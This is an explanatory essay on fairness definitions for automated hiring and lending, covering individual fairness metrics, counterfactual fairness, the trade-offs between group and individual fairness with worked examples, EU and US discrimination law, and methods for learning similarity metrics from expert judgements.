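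Title VII, the US federal statute on employment discrimination, is a further obstacle. It makes a practice unlawful if race or sex was "a motivating factor" for it, even alongside other motives, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) note in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. A rule that openly gives the same degree two different values seems unlikely to pass that test. Dwork and colleagues would at least make such adjustments in the public metric rather than leave them to an employer's private judgement.

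### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare across groups in another way. They regard a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. This comparison also changes whatever the attribute causes, while the pair condition keeps everything except the attribute fixed.

This requires a causal model, which is a diagram of what influences what, with an equation for each influence. A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other observed features, and Ŷ is the system's prediction. U stands for background factors that nobody observes and that nothing in the diagram influences. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for all x, a and y and every alternative value a′,

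P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ in the model and recalculating everything that depends on it. Both sides of the equation are about the same person, whose actual features are x and actual attribute is a.

*Counterfactual Fairness* gives the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. The example assumes that aggressive driving affects both whether people have accidents and whether they own a red car. Race also affects whether they own a red car, because members of one group happen to like red cars, but it doesn't affect aggression or accidents. The insurer can observe race and the car's color, but not aggression.

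Suppose the strength of a driver's preference for red cars is X = U + 2A, where U is the driver's aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of the group that likes red cars and 0 for everyone else.

1. A member of the group has a preference of 5, so her aggressiveness must be 3.
2. Set A to 0, as if she belonged to the other group, and leave her aggressiveness at 3.
3. Recalculate her preference, which is now 3.

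An insurer that sets its prices by X alone meets the pair condition, because it ignores race. But its rule is not counterfactually fair, because it charges her for a 5 when she would have paid for a 3 in the other group. An insurer that uses X − 2A is counterfactually fair, because it charges her for a 3 in both cases. But it breaks the pair condition, because two drivers with the same preference of 5 pay different prices if only one of them is in the group.

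Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition differs from comparing separate people who share the same features, but later summaries sometimes don't distinguish between the two. For example, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains counterfactual fairness with a loan decision that stays the same if the applicant's race changes and "all other attributes remain constant", which is much closer to the pair condition.

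Counterfactual fairness handles the two cultures better than the pair condition does. Suppose a minority student who chose engineering would have chosen finance if she had grown up in the majority. The blind firm rejects her, but would have interviewed her as a majority student who chose finance. The firm that knows both cultures interviews her in either case.

Counterfactual fairness is hard to apply. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that the protected attribute does not influence. If gender has influenced a woman's school subjects, jobs and working hours, hardly anything on her CV meets this condition. The system then has to estimate hidden factors, such as talent, and the estimate can be no better than the causal model used to make it.

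The definition also stops decision-makers from acting on some true information. Kusner and colleagues discuss people who default on loans because an employer refused them a job on account of their race. Even a lender that knew who would default could not base its decisions on that, because race is one of the causes. Similarly, an employer would have to disregard an applicant's lack of a skill if earlier discrimination caused it. People who agree about the causal diagram may still disagree about whether that is fair. Some versions of the definition allow a system to use certain features that the protected attribute influences, but somebody has to choose which ones.

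Researchers also dispute how much counterfactual fairness adds to statistical parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, show that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies statistical parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies statistical parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The first result is easy to follow. If the background factors have the same distribution in every group, and changing the group never changes anyone's prediction, then the predictions have the same distribution in every group.

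But parity alone doesn't protect individuals in the way counterfactual fairness does. The firm that drew the women's names from a hat achieved parity, but it left its best-qualified female applicant's interview to chance, when she would have been sure of one as a man. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two are equivalent.

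### Can race or gender change while everything else stays the same?

The pair condition and counterfactual fairness both assume that one can change a person's race or gender without changing anything else about them, at least on paper. Much thinking about discrimination law assumes this too. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

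Kohler-Hausmann argues that comparing people who differ only in race misunderstands what race is. On her view, race is a social status that slavery, segregation and other practices have built up over centuries, and it affects how people interpret everything else about a person. Two candidates of different races can therefore have formally similar credentials, but they can't be identical except for race. A researcher who wants to give a Black and a white applicant "the same" education could list the same diploma, or one from a mostly white school, or one from an integrated school. An employer would infer something different about the two applicants from each choice, and none of the choices is neutral. She makes the same point about gender with a man and a woman who apply for a job with identical CVs and in identical skirts, since a skirt doesn't mean the same thing on a man as on a woman.

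Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a related objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that one could change without changing the others. A standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. Pearl's diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through the choice of department.

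Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that society's expectations about which subjects suit men and women are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in that society, not effects of some separate thing called sex. They compare sex to religion. It makes little sense, they argue, to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection, because these make Catholicism what it is. They accept that an individual Catholic may skip Mass, but say this does not separate Mass from Catholicism as a social category.

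If they are right, the calculation for the insured driver has no clear meaning for many real features, because changing the attribute would change what the rest of the diagram refers to. Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a more general difficulty in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). Anyone applying counterfactual fairness must first decide which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours.

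*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals to avoid assuming modularity. The analyst keeps the causal laws intact and asks which earlier circumstances would have been different if the person had belonged to another group, instead of forcing the attribute to a new value. Someone still has to decide which of the possible histories matter.

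### Changing the signal instead

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) replies that a test for discrimination doesn't have to change anybody's race. When the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with stereotypically Black or white names, they changed a signal of race. Weinberger describes such tests with three variables: a category C, a signal S and an outcome Y. The experimenter leaves C unchanged, gives S the value it would have if C were different, and observes Y.

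This works only if the names reliably signal race. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore surveyed people beforehand and left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American, because respondents did not perceive them that way.

Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. It is a social fact that people value an original far more than a near-perfect copy. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer for it. A social construct can therefore have effects that an experiment can measure. Weinberger adds that the law needs some distinction of this kind, because without it nobody could tell an employer who rejects a person because of race from one who simply dislikes that person.

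The reply is most convincing when there are few signals to change. Some academics had the first US presidential debate of 2016 re-enacted with a man in Hillary Clinton's role and a woman in Donald Trump's, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People react differently to a man's smile and a woman's, so perhaps a fair comparison should have changed the smiling too. Other gestures might then need changing, and it is hard to say where to stop. Weinberger accepts that causal tests stop making sense when the list of signals is open-ended.

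A CV is an easier case than a debate because software that scores text can use only the words it receives. But Weinberger concedes that the experiment with names would fail if employers could still infer race from an applicant's neighbourhood or college, which CVs usually mention.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, criticise a similar reply, that experiments change the employer's perception of race. They argue that this perception is not a single, separate belief. In several studies, typically Black names also led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher who states on both CVs that the applicant has no criminal record therefore removes part of what the name would normally convey. This may be justified because people with equal records deserve equal treatment, but that is a view about justice,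 and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend it.

The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about why they work. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that tests with paired applicants can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with the credentials in the study should be treated the same. Weinberger accepts that social and moral judgements determine which signals to change. If both are right, applying the pair condition still requires deciding who is similar to whom. Suppose two CVs each mention three years at home with young children, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. A tester who requires the same score for both has already decided that those three years should count the same for a father as for a mother.

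## Does similar treatment of individuals lead to fair results?

A firm can treat every pair of similar applicants similarly and still interview one group at twice the rate of another. Dwork and colleagues derived the exact limit on this gap, which depends on how far apart the metric places the two groups. The Lipschitz condition allows only a small gap if nearly every woman has a close counterpart among the men, but a large one if most of the women are far from most of the men.

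### The largest gap between two groups

They measure how far apart two groups are by the Earthmover distance. Picture each group as a pile of earth, heaped up wherever the metric places its members, with the same total weight for both groups. Moving a share h of the earth from person x to person y costs h × d(x, y). The Earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one pile into the other:

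d_EM(S, T) = the smallest possible sum, over all pairs x and y, of h(x, y) × d(x, y).

Suppose the condition uses the statistical distance, and the metric obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1. Then the largest gap in outcome rates between groups S and T that a rule can produce while satisfying the condition equals the earthmover distance between them, d_EM(S, T).

For example, a firm might have 100 applicants from a minority and 900 from the majority. The metric divides them into a stronger and a weaker type, with distance 0 within each type and 0.6 between the two. The weaker type makes up 90 per cent of the minority but only 10 per cent of the majority. Making the minority's distribution match the majority's would mean moving 80 per cent of it from the weaker type to the stronger, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The condition therefore allows the groups' interview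 rates to differ by up to 48 percentage points. The firm reaches that limit if it interviews every stronger applicant and gives each weaker one a 40 per cent chance. It then interviews 94 per cent of the majority and 46 per cent of the minority.

Half of the proof is short. Any plan for moving the earth pairs shares of one group with shares of the other. The gap between the groups' interview rates is the average difference in chances between partners, and the condition limits each difference to d(x, y). So the gap can't exceed the average distance between partners under any plan, including the plan that makes this average smallest.

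The other half shows that some rule reaches the limit. To find the most unequal compliant rule, we choose everyone's chances to maximise the gap, subject to the limit for each pair. This is a linear program, so it has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual has one unknown for each pairwise limit, which represents the amount of earth moved between those two people, and each unit moved adds d(x, y) to the total being minimised. It also has one constraint per person, which makes the net amount of earth leaving that point equal the difference between the two piles there. The dual is therefore the earth-moving problem.

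Chances must also lie between 0 and 1. Only the differences between them matter, so we can shift them all until the smallest is 0. The largest is then at most 1, because we assumed that no distance exceeds 1. Without that assumption, the equality can fail. If the two types in the example were at distance 3, the Earthmover distance would be 2.4, but the gap could not exceed 80 percentage points.

For the relative distance, which compares ratios of probabilities, Dwork and colleagues proved only that the gap can't exceed the Earthmover distance. They left the exact size of the gap as an open question, but it is easy to calculate for the two types in the example. The most unequal chances allowed are about 65 and 35 per cent, so the gap between the groups is 23 points instead of 48.

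The theorem can also be used to calculate how much harm a proxy can do. The software rejects everyone with a long employment gap, which 30 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men have. If the applicants are otherwise alike and the metric puts people with and without such a gap at distance 0.1, the rejection rates for men and women can differ by at most 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points. Rejecting everyone with a gap would create a difference of 25 points, which meets the fairness condition only if the distance is 1. Whoever sets that distance therefore also decides how large a difference between men and women is acceptable.

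If the metric separates the groups, the condition gives the minority little protection. Dwork and colleagues describe a population with the same proportions as the 1,000 applicants. One type has higher credit scores than the other, and the metric places the two types very far apart. A bank shows the first type a loan on good terms and the second a loan on worse but reasonable terms. It could replace the second advert with a hostile message designed to drive customers away. The bank would lose 90 of its 100 minority customers and only 90 of its 900 majority customers, even though similar people would all still see the same thing.

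### When equal rates hide bad treatment

Statistical parity would stop this bank, but a firm can satisfy parity and still treat individuals unfairly, for example by deliberately picking a group's unqualified members. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy. They add that it doesn't require malice, because a firm that picks members of the group at random will give the group the same bad record by accident.

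Another example is subset targeting. An advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of two groups, but chooses minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who almost certainly don't. Nearly everyone who clicks then belongs to the minority. An employer could keep women out in the same way, by showing a job advert to men who are looking for work and to an equal share of women who aren't.

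Parity for a group also doesn't guarantee parity for the smaller groups within it. Binns discusses a version of this problem called fairness gerrymandering. Suppose 100 people apply for a job: 25 Black women, 25 Black men, 25 white women and 25 white men. The firm interviews all the Black men and all the white women. Half of the women, half of the men, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants get an interview, but no Black woman does. Auditors can also check combinations of attributes, but Binns notes that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The Lipschitz condition doesn't require a list of groups. If the metric puts these 100 people close together, the firm can't interview everyone in one subgroup and nobody in another.

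### Fair affirmative action

The obvious response is to require both parity and the Lipschitz condition, but this can leave the firm with nothing useful to do. In the example with 1,000 applicants, let p be a stronger applicant's chance of an interview and q a weaker one's. Parity requires

0.1p + 0.9q = 0.9p + 0.1q,

which is true only if p = q. Everyone must then have the same chance, and the firm might as well not read the applications.

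Dwork and colleagues therefore propose "fair affirmative action," which imposes parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxes it between groups.

1. Match each minority applicant with one or more majority applicants, using probabilities, so that the minority as a whole is spread evenly over the majority. Similar minority applicants must have similar matches. Among the matchings that achieve this, choose the one with the smallest average distance.
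2. Solve the usual linear program for the majority alone, but add to the loss for each majority applicant a share of the loss for the minority applicants matched with them.
3. Give each minority applicant the average treatment of their matches.

Suppose the firm loses 1 for each stronger applicant it rejects and 1 for each weaker applicant it interviews. The ten stronger minority applicants match with stronger majority applicants. The 90 weaker ones must also match with stronger majority applicants eight times out of nine, because the majority has so few weaker members. The chances of an interview are then:

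| Applicants | Number | Lipschitz condition only | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, stronger | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Minority, weaker | 90 | 40% | 93% |
| Majority, stronger | 810 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority, weaker | 90 | 40% | 40% |
| Minority rate | | 46% | 94% |
| Majority rate | | 94% | 94% |

The 90 weaker applicants from the majority are disadvantaged. The metric puts them at distance 0 from 90 minority applicants who have more than twice their chance of an interview. Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on such breaches. A minority applicant's largest breach is the most by which the difference in treatment between them and any majority applicant exceeds the permitted distance. The average of these largest breaches can't be more than the average distance of the matching. Here both averages are 0.48, which is also the gap the Lipschitz condition had allowed between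 the groups.

The matching prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy by treating the minority's strongest applicants like the majority's strongest. It would be simpler to require parity and apply the condition only within each group, but that would not prevent the prophecy. The firm could interview all the weaker minority applicants and give the ten stronger ones a 40 per cent chance of an interview. The minority's rate would still be 94 per cent, and similar people within each group would still get similar treatment.

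Dwork and colleagues give two reasons for relaxing the condition only between groups. Preferential treatment by definition treats the groups differently, and comparisons across groups may also be less reliable than comparisons within them. An admissions officer might confidently rank two pupils from the same school system but struggle to compare either with a pupil from another. Dwork and colleagues also suggest a variant that gives the firm no say in how the minority is treated, for instance when the firm knows little about that group. All this assumes that the groups don't overlap. The researchers left overlapping groups for future work, such as when a woman from an ethnic minority belongs to two protected groups.

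### Changing the metric instead

The firm could also keep the Lipschitz condition and change the metric. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a search for a metric that stays as close as possible to the old one while making the Earthmover distance between the groups small. The theorem then implies that any rule satisfying the condition under the new metric comes close to parity.

They link this to a common argument for affirmative action, that test scores miss potential people have had no chance to develop. On this view, the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest from the rest of the population, even if their scores differ. Some US colleges acted on this idea by adding points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. In an example from Binns, an admissions panel decides that adversity lowers one group's scores by an average of 100 points. The metric then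 treats a score of 1500 from that group like 1600 from the other. It can also adjust for something more specific than group membership, such as having taken the exam in a second language.

Fair affirmative action and an adjusted metric can lead a firm to interview the same people. Under fair affirmative action, the firm openly treats similar people differently. Adjusting the metric changes who counts as similar, so the firm still follows the rule of treating similar people similarly. Whether parity conflicts with individual fairness therefore depends on the metric.

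### Is the conflict real?

Binns argues that the conflict between individual fairness and group fairness is largely only apparent, although many machine learning papers assume it is real and look for the best compromise. In his view, the important question is why the groups' scores differ, and each explanation supports both an individual measure and a group measure.

If unjust social structures cause the difference between groups, a decision-maker can adjust the metric or require statistical parity. If free choices cause it, the decision-maker can use the raw scores as the metric or require equal calibration, which means that predictions come true equally often in each group. Equal calibration is a group measure, but it allows groups to receive favorable decisions at different rates. The familiar conflict between statistical parity and the raw metric comes from opposite beliefs about what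 causes the difference. An adjusted metric can conflict with equal calibration for the same reason.

In one of Binns's examples, a bank finds that women have repaid loans less reliably than men, partly because its clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines. The bank could correct for this in the similarity metric or through a group fairness measure. Either way, a man might complain that he had lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. Individual fairness was supposed to prevent such complaints, but it does so only with an uncorrected metric.

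Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness is better because it treats people as individuals. A trained model still judges each person by what similar people did before. A good explanation for a bad year doesn't help an applicant unless the recorded features include it. Judging people case by case would mean considering information that nobody planned to collect, and Binns suggests that anyone who wants this should ask whether to use machine learning at all.

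This argument is convincing about principles but leaves much to disagree about in practice. Group differences usually have several causes, and nobody knows the exact share of each. A flat bonus of 100 points goes to the wealthy members of a disadvantaged group as well as the poor ones. It also equalises the groups' average scores, but the share of each group above a high cut-off may still differ because one group's scores may be more spread out. So an adjusted metric and a parity requirement can select different people, even when both are based on the same belief about injustice.

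Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, start with a model's prediction for each person, such as a student's future grade average, and ask how to achieve parity while changing the predictions as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. With equal numbers of men and women, the best method is to replace each person's prediction with the average of the men's and women's predictions at the same percentile.

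Suppose the predictions average 3.0 for men and 3.4 for women, with the same spread in each group. The best adjustment raises every man's prediction by 0.2 and lowers every woman's by 0.2. If a man and a woman both started at 3.2, he ends up at 3.4 and she at 3.0.

Xu and Strohmer use a version of the Lipschitz condition in which distance depends only on the original prediction, so this man and woman are at distance 0. The condition limits the difference in their results to a fixed multiple of that distance, so they must get the same result. Xu and Strohmer proved that unless parity holds from the start, the best adjustment violates the condition for any multiple, provided that the adjustment is defined for every possible prediction in every group. So does any optimal partial adjustment, however small. Adding random noise with an average of zero doesn't help if the condition applies to people's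 expected results.

Full parity is easier to reconcile with a looser condition, which requires only that people whose predictions differ by less than ε get results that differ by less than δ. The two are compatible if nobody's prediction has to move by more than (δ − ε)/2. In the example, everyone's prediction moves by 0.2, so if ε is 0.1, a δ of 0.5 is enough. If δ is 0.3, the condition is guaranteed to hold only for moves of up to 0.1, half of the full adjustment, which leaves half of the disparity in place.

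The impossibility result shows only that optimal parity is incompatible with the raw metric, which ignores group membership. That metric rules out different treatment for a man and a woman with the same prediction, so Xu and Strohmer's strict condition includes the pair condition. The percentile method can satisfy the Lipschitz condition if the metric instead puts people close together when they hold similar positions within their own groups. Xu and Strohmer distinguish this "relative similarity" from the "absolute similarity" in their theorem, so their proof fits well with Binns's argument.

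### Treating everybody equally badly

Even a good metric and equal rates for every group don't guarantee a fair result. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. It treats similar people similarly because it treats everyone the same, but applicants who could have done well at college can reasonably call it unfair. In another of his cases, a system gives similar people similar scores for their risk of committing another crime, and then its creators raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between scores don't change, so similar people still get similar scores. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness and can't define it.

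Fleisher is unconvinced by the reply that these systems are bad in some other way, perhaps unjust or harmful, but not unfair. John Rawls's influential account treats justice as fairness, which makes the two hard to separate. Many philosophers also think fairness requires treatment that one can justify to the person affected, and nobody could justify an arbitrary increase in a risk score. Even if the reply succeeded, individual fairness would matter less, because it would permit decisions that are clearly wrong.

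Requiring that similar individuals be treated similarly constrains decisions, but it isn't a full account of fairness. Dwork and colleagues use the decision-maker's loss function to pick a useful rule from those that comply. A college could comply by rejecting everybody, but it won't if it needs students. This works only if the decision-maker's interests also protect the people it judges. An insurer may profit from rating all its customers as riskier than they are, and the condition wouldn't prevent this.

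If hiring software deducts 20 points from every CV, the harm depends on how the employer uses the scores. An employer who interviews the ten highest scorers will interview the same people as before, but if there is a fixed pass mark, the deduction could exclude dozens of qualified applicants.

Fleisher still regards individual fairness as a useful tool. A clear violation is evidence of unfairness, and compliance is some evidence of fairness, though other findings can outweigh it. He recommends using individual fairness together with group measures, partly because a biased metric may produce a pattern visible only in group totals.

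### How discrimination law compares

EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. It discriminates indirectly if its apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The corresponding US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Under Title VII, an employer whose practice causes a disparate impact must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

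Direct discrimination and disparate treatment resemble a breach of the pair condition, while indirect discrimination and disparate impact start from group results. But neither legal system requires equal rates across groups, because an employer can justify a difference. Nor does discrimination law generally require similar treatment for similar people. For example, rejecting every applicant born in March would violate any sensible version of fairness through awareness, but it would not usually break discrimination law.

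Both systems also limit affirmative action, which EU law calls positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the rule left room for an individual assessment of each candidate. These rulings would make it hard to defend the automatic advantage in the table above, 93 per cent against 40 for equally qualified people.

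The US Supreme Court upheld voluntary affirmative action plans in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987). However, a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treated CV-scoring software as an employment test, a group-adjusted metric could be unlawful.

US enforcement has changed sharply since 2025. Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact claims, as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* reports that in June 2026 government lawyers advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. In their opinion,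 an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. People who bring a claim must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

The EEOC then withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, effective 6 July, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). By October it had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that withdrawing guidance does not change Title VII, including its rules on disparate impact. Former EEOC officials quoted by FindLaw add that the Supreme Court has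 not overturned *Weber* or *Johnson*, and warn that employers who adopt voluntary affirmative action plans face more legal risk without the guidance.

The EU's AI Act classifies software for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. Providers of this software will have to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market before that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

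The same regulation lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. An employer in the EU may therefore be able to check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, even if the software never receives anyone's ethnicity.

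## Who decides which people are similar?

The same interview list can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under one metric and violate it under another, so the condition protects people only as well as the metric d captures who is similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues conceded that d is hard to obtain and left others to supply it. Several researchers have since tried to build a metric from human judgements, mostly in theory or with stand-ins for the human judges. Fleisher argues that for some tasks no accurate metric can exist.

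### Is a master's degree worth two years' work, or six?

Suppose Ana has a bachelor's degree and one year's experience, Ben has a master's degree and one year's experience, and Carla has a bachelor's degree and five years' experience. Is Ana more like Ben or Carla? *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists education and job experience among the typical inputs to hiring software, so anyone designing a similarity metric for hiring can hardly avoid the question.

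Suppose each year of experience adds 0.05 to the distance. The two metrics below differ only in how many years of experience a master's degree is worth.

| Pair | Master's worth two years | Master's worth six years |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Under the first metric Ana is closer to Ben, and under the second she is closer to Carla. If an employer is certain to interview Ben, the fairness condition, using statistical distance, guarantees Ana at least a 90 per cent chance of an interview under the first metric but only 70 per cent under the second. Neither metric is preferable on mathematical grounds. A research laboratory and a building firm might reasonably disagree about which to use, and both might also think that people learn less in their fifth year of experience than in their second.

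The weights also affect groups. Suppose the women who apply have two years less experience than otherwise similar men because they spent that time looking after children. With a weight of 0.05 a year, the condition allows the interview rates of men and women to differ by up to 10 percentage points, and with a weight of 0.1 a year, by up to 20.

### Asking experts for distances

The measures that institutions already use are one starting point, though Dwork and colleagues admit that a credit score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. Where no such measure exists, they think machine learning could supply distances between people within the majority or within the protected group, but that comparing people across the two groups may need human insight.

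Metric labelling is one way to combine these. A computer first builds a metric for the majority. Experts then indicate which majority members each minority member resembles for the task, and the computer places each minority member in that metric to fit these judgments. In hiring, an expert might match a candidate from an unfamiliar school system with a local candidate of similar promise.

Experts could also score pairs directly. Suppose there is a correct metric d\*, which the experts can report one pair at a time. Dwork and colleagues ask how many pairs the experts must score before a computer can work out a metric d that satisfies

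max{d(x, y)/d\*(x, y), d\*(x, y)/d(x, y)} ≤ C

for every pair. If C is 2, two people whose true distance is 0.1 could end up anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2. Scoring all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 applicants, at a minute each, would take one expert more than four years of full-time work. Dwork and colleagues thought that existing techniques for summarising large tables of distances might reduce this, especially if a few pairs could be badly wrong, but they did not work out a procedure.

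In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) relies on an "arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can judge who is similar to whom without having to explain why. People find it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so Ilvento mostly asks the arbiter the easier question of which of two people is more similar to a third, for example whether Ana is more similar to Ben or to Carla.

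She also noticed that a metric for individual fairness doesn't have to be accurate in both directions. If it understates a distance, the rule becomes stricter than necessary, but nobody loses protection. She therefore looks for a "submetric", which never overstates a distance by more than a small error α. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Choose one person, r, as a reference point.
2. Ask the arbiter whether r is closer to x or to y, for enough pairs x and y to sort everyone by their distance from r.
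3. Ask for the actual distance from r to the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two distances differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the smaller distance.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as the difference between their distances from r.

The triangle inequality ensures that this difference can't exceed the true distance, apart from the rounding in step 3. For 1,000 applicants, the arbiter would answer roughly 10,000 easy questions and, if α is 0.05, at most a few hundred hard ones.

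With Ana as the reference point and the first metric in the table, Ben is at 0.1 and Carla at 0.2. The estimated distance between Ben and Carla is only 0.1, although the true distance is 0.3, so an employer would have to treat them much more alike than the arbiter thinks necessary. Two people at the same distance from the reference point get an estimate of 0, even if they are very different. Ilvento therefore uses several reference points and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. Adding Ben as a second reference point gives the correct distance, 0.3. She proved that a random set of reference points preserves much of the distance between most pairs if enough people have many close neighbours and enough pairs are far apart.

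To extend the metric to new applicants, Ilvento assumes that a computer can learn to tell whether someone is within a given distance of a reference point. The main results also assume that the arbiter is consistent and that all arbiters agree. A second version of the procedure allows some error in the numbers and lets arbiters call a comparison too close to decide. Ilvento proves what the procedure would achieve but doesn't test it with real arbiters.

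She expects real arbiters to disagree, and calls this "a feature, not a bug", because they would be arguing about particular people instead of abstract principles. She doesn't settle who should appoint them, or whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. If the arbiters agree with each other but the computer can't learn to reproduce their judgements, she suggests the task may always need human oversight.

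### Protecting groups with a sample of scores

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, don't try to reconstruct the metric at all. They ask experts to score a random sample of pairs, and accept that no sample can protect every individual if the metric might follow any pattern. Their weaker requirement, metric multifairness, applies to averages over many sets of pairs. If f(x) is the score that a system gives to person x, on a scale from −1 to 1, then for every set S in a chosen collection,

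average over S of |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average over S of d(x, x′) + τ,

where τ is a small allowance.

Who is protected depends on the choice of sets. Suppose one set contains every pair of a Black and a white loan applicant. If white applicants have better credit on average, the average distance may be large, and a bank could then treat every white applicant better than every Black applicant, even the well-qualified Black applicants. A set that pairs only the well-qualified members of each group would have a small average distance and would prevent this. Nobody knows in advance which sets have small distances, so Kim and colleagues use a very large collection of overlapping sets, such as every set that a short combination of recorded features can define.

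The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. Leaving out constants and minor factors, it is log(number of sets/δ)/(γτ²), where δ is the chance of failure and γ is the smallest share of the sampled pairs that any set contains. With a million sets, a 5 per cent chance of failure, and γ and τ both 0.1, the formula gives about 17,000 scored pairs. With a trillion sets, it gives about 31,000.

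Protecting individuals requires a larger sample. If the pairs in a set are on average at most ε apart, then in at least a share 1 − p of them the two scores differ by at most (ε + τ)/p. With ε and τ both at 0.01, the scores differ by at most 0.2 in at least 90 per cent of the pairs. But reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a sample 100 times as large, about 1.7 million pairs. A group that makes up less than a share γ of the sample has no guarantee of its own, although whoever draws the sample can deliberately include more of its members.

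Kim and colleagues proved that any algorithm using far fewer scored pairs than theirs must give nearly useless predictions for some problems. Searching a huge collection for violations can also take too long, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast method works for every collection. Their procedure can adjust an existing model's predictions without access to its training data, which is useful in practice. They presented the results as theory and left experiments to others.

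### Asking who is equally deserving

Another approach drops numerical distances. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, for people to say how similar two individuals are, but much easier to say whether they are equally deserving. Its example is a recruiter comparing two computer scientists for an academic job. Researchers in machine learning collect more citations than those in programming languages, so the recruiter may know that two candidates with very different citation counts are equally strong without being able to write a formula for it.

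Lahoti and colleagues record such judgements in a "fairness graph", in which each person is a point and a line joins two people who deserve similar treatment. They then replace each person's data with a shorter list of numbers, chosen to keep people with similar data close together and to bring linked people close together. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the links get. A prediction model trained on the new numbers will tend to treat linked people alike. The method requires judgements about only some of the people in the training data and none about new applicants.

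In return, the method no longer guarantees similar treatment. The links only make it more likely, and they don't indicate how much difference in treatment is acceptable between people who aren't linked.

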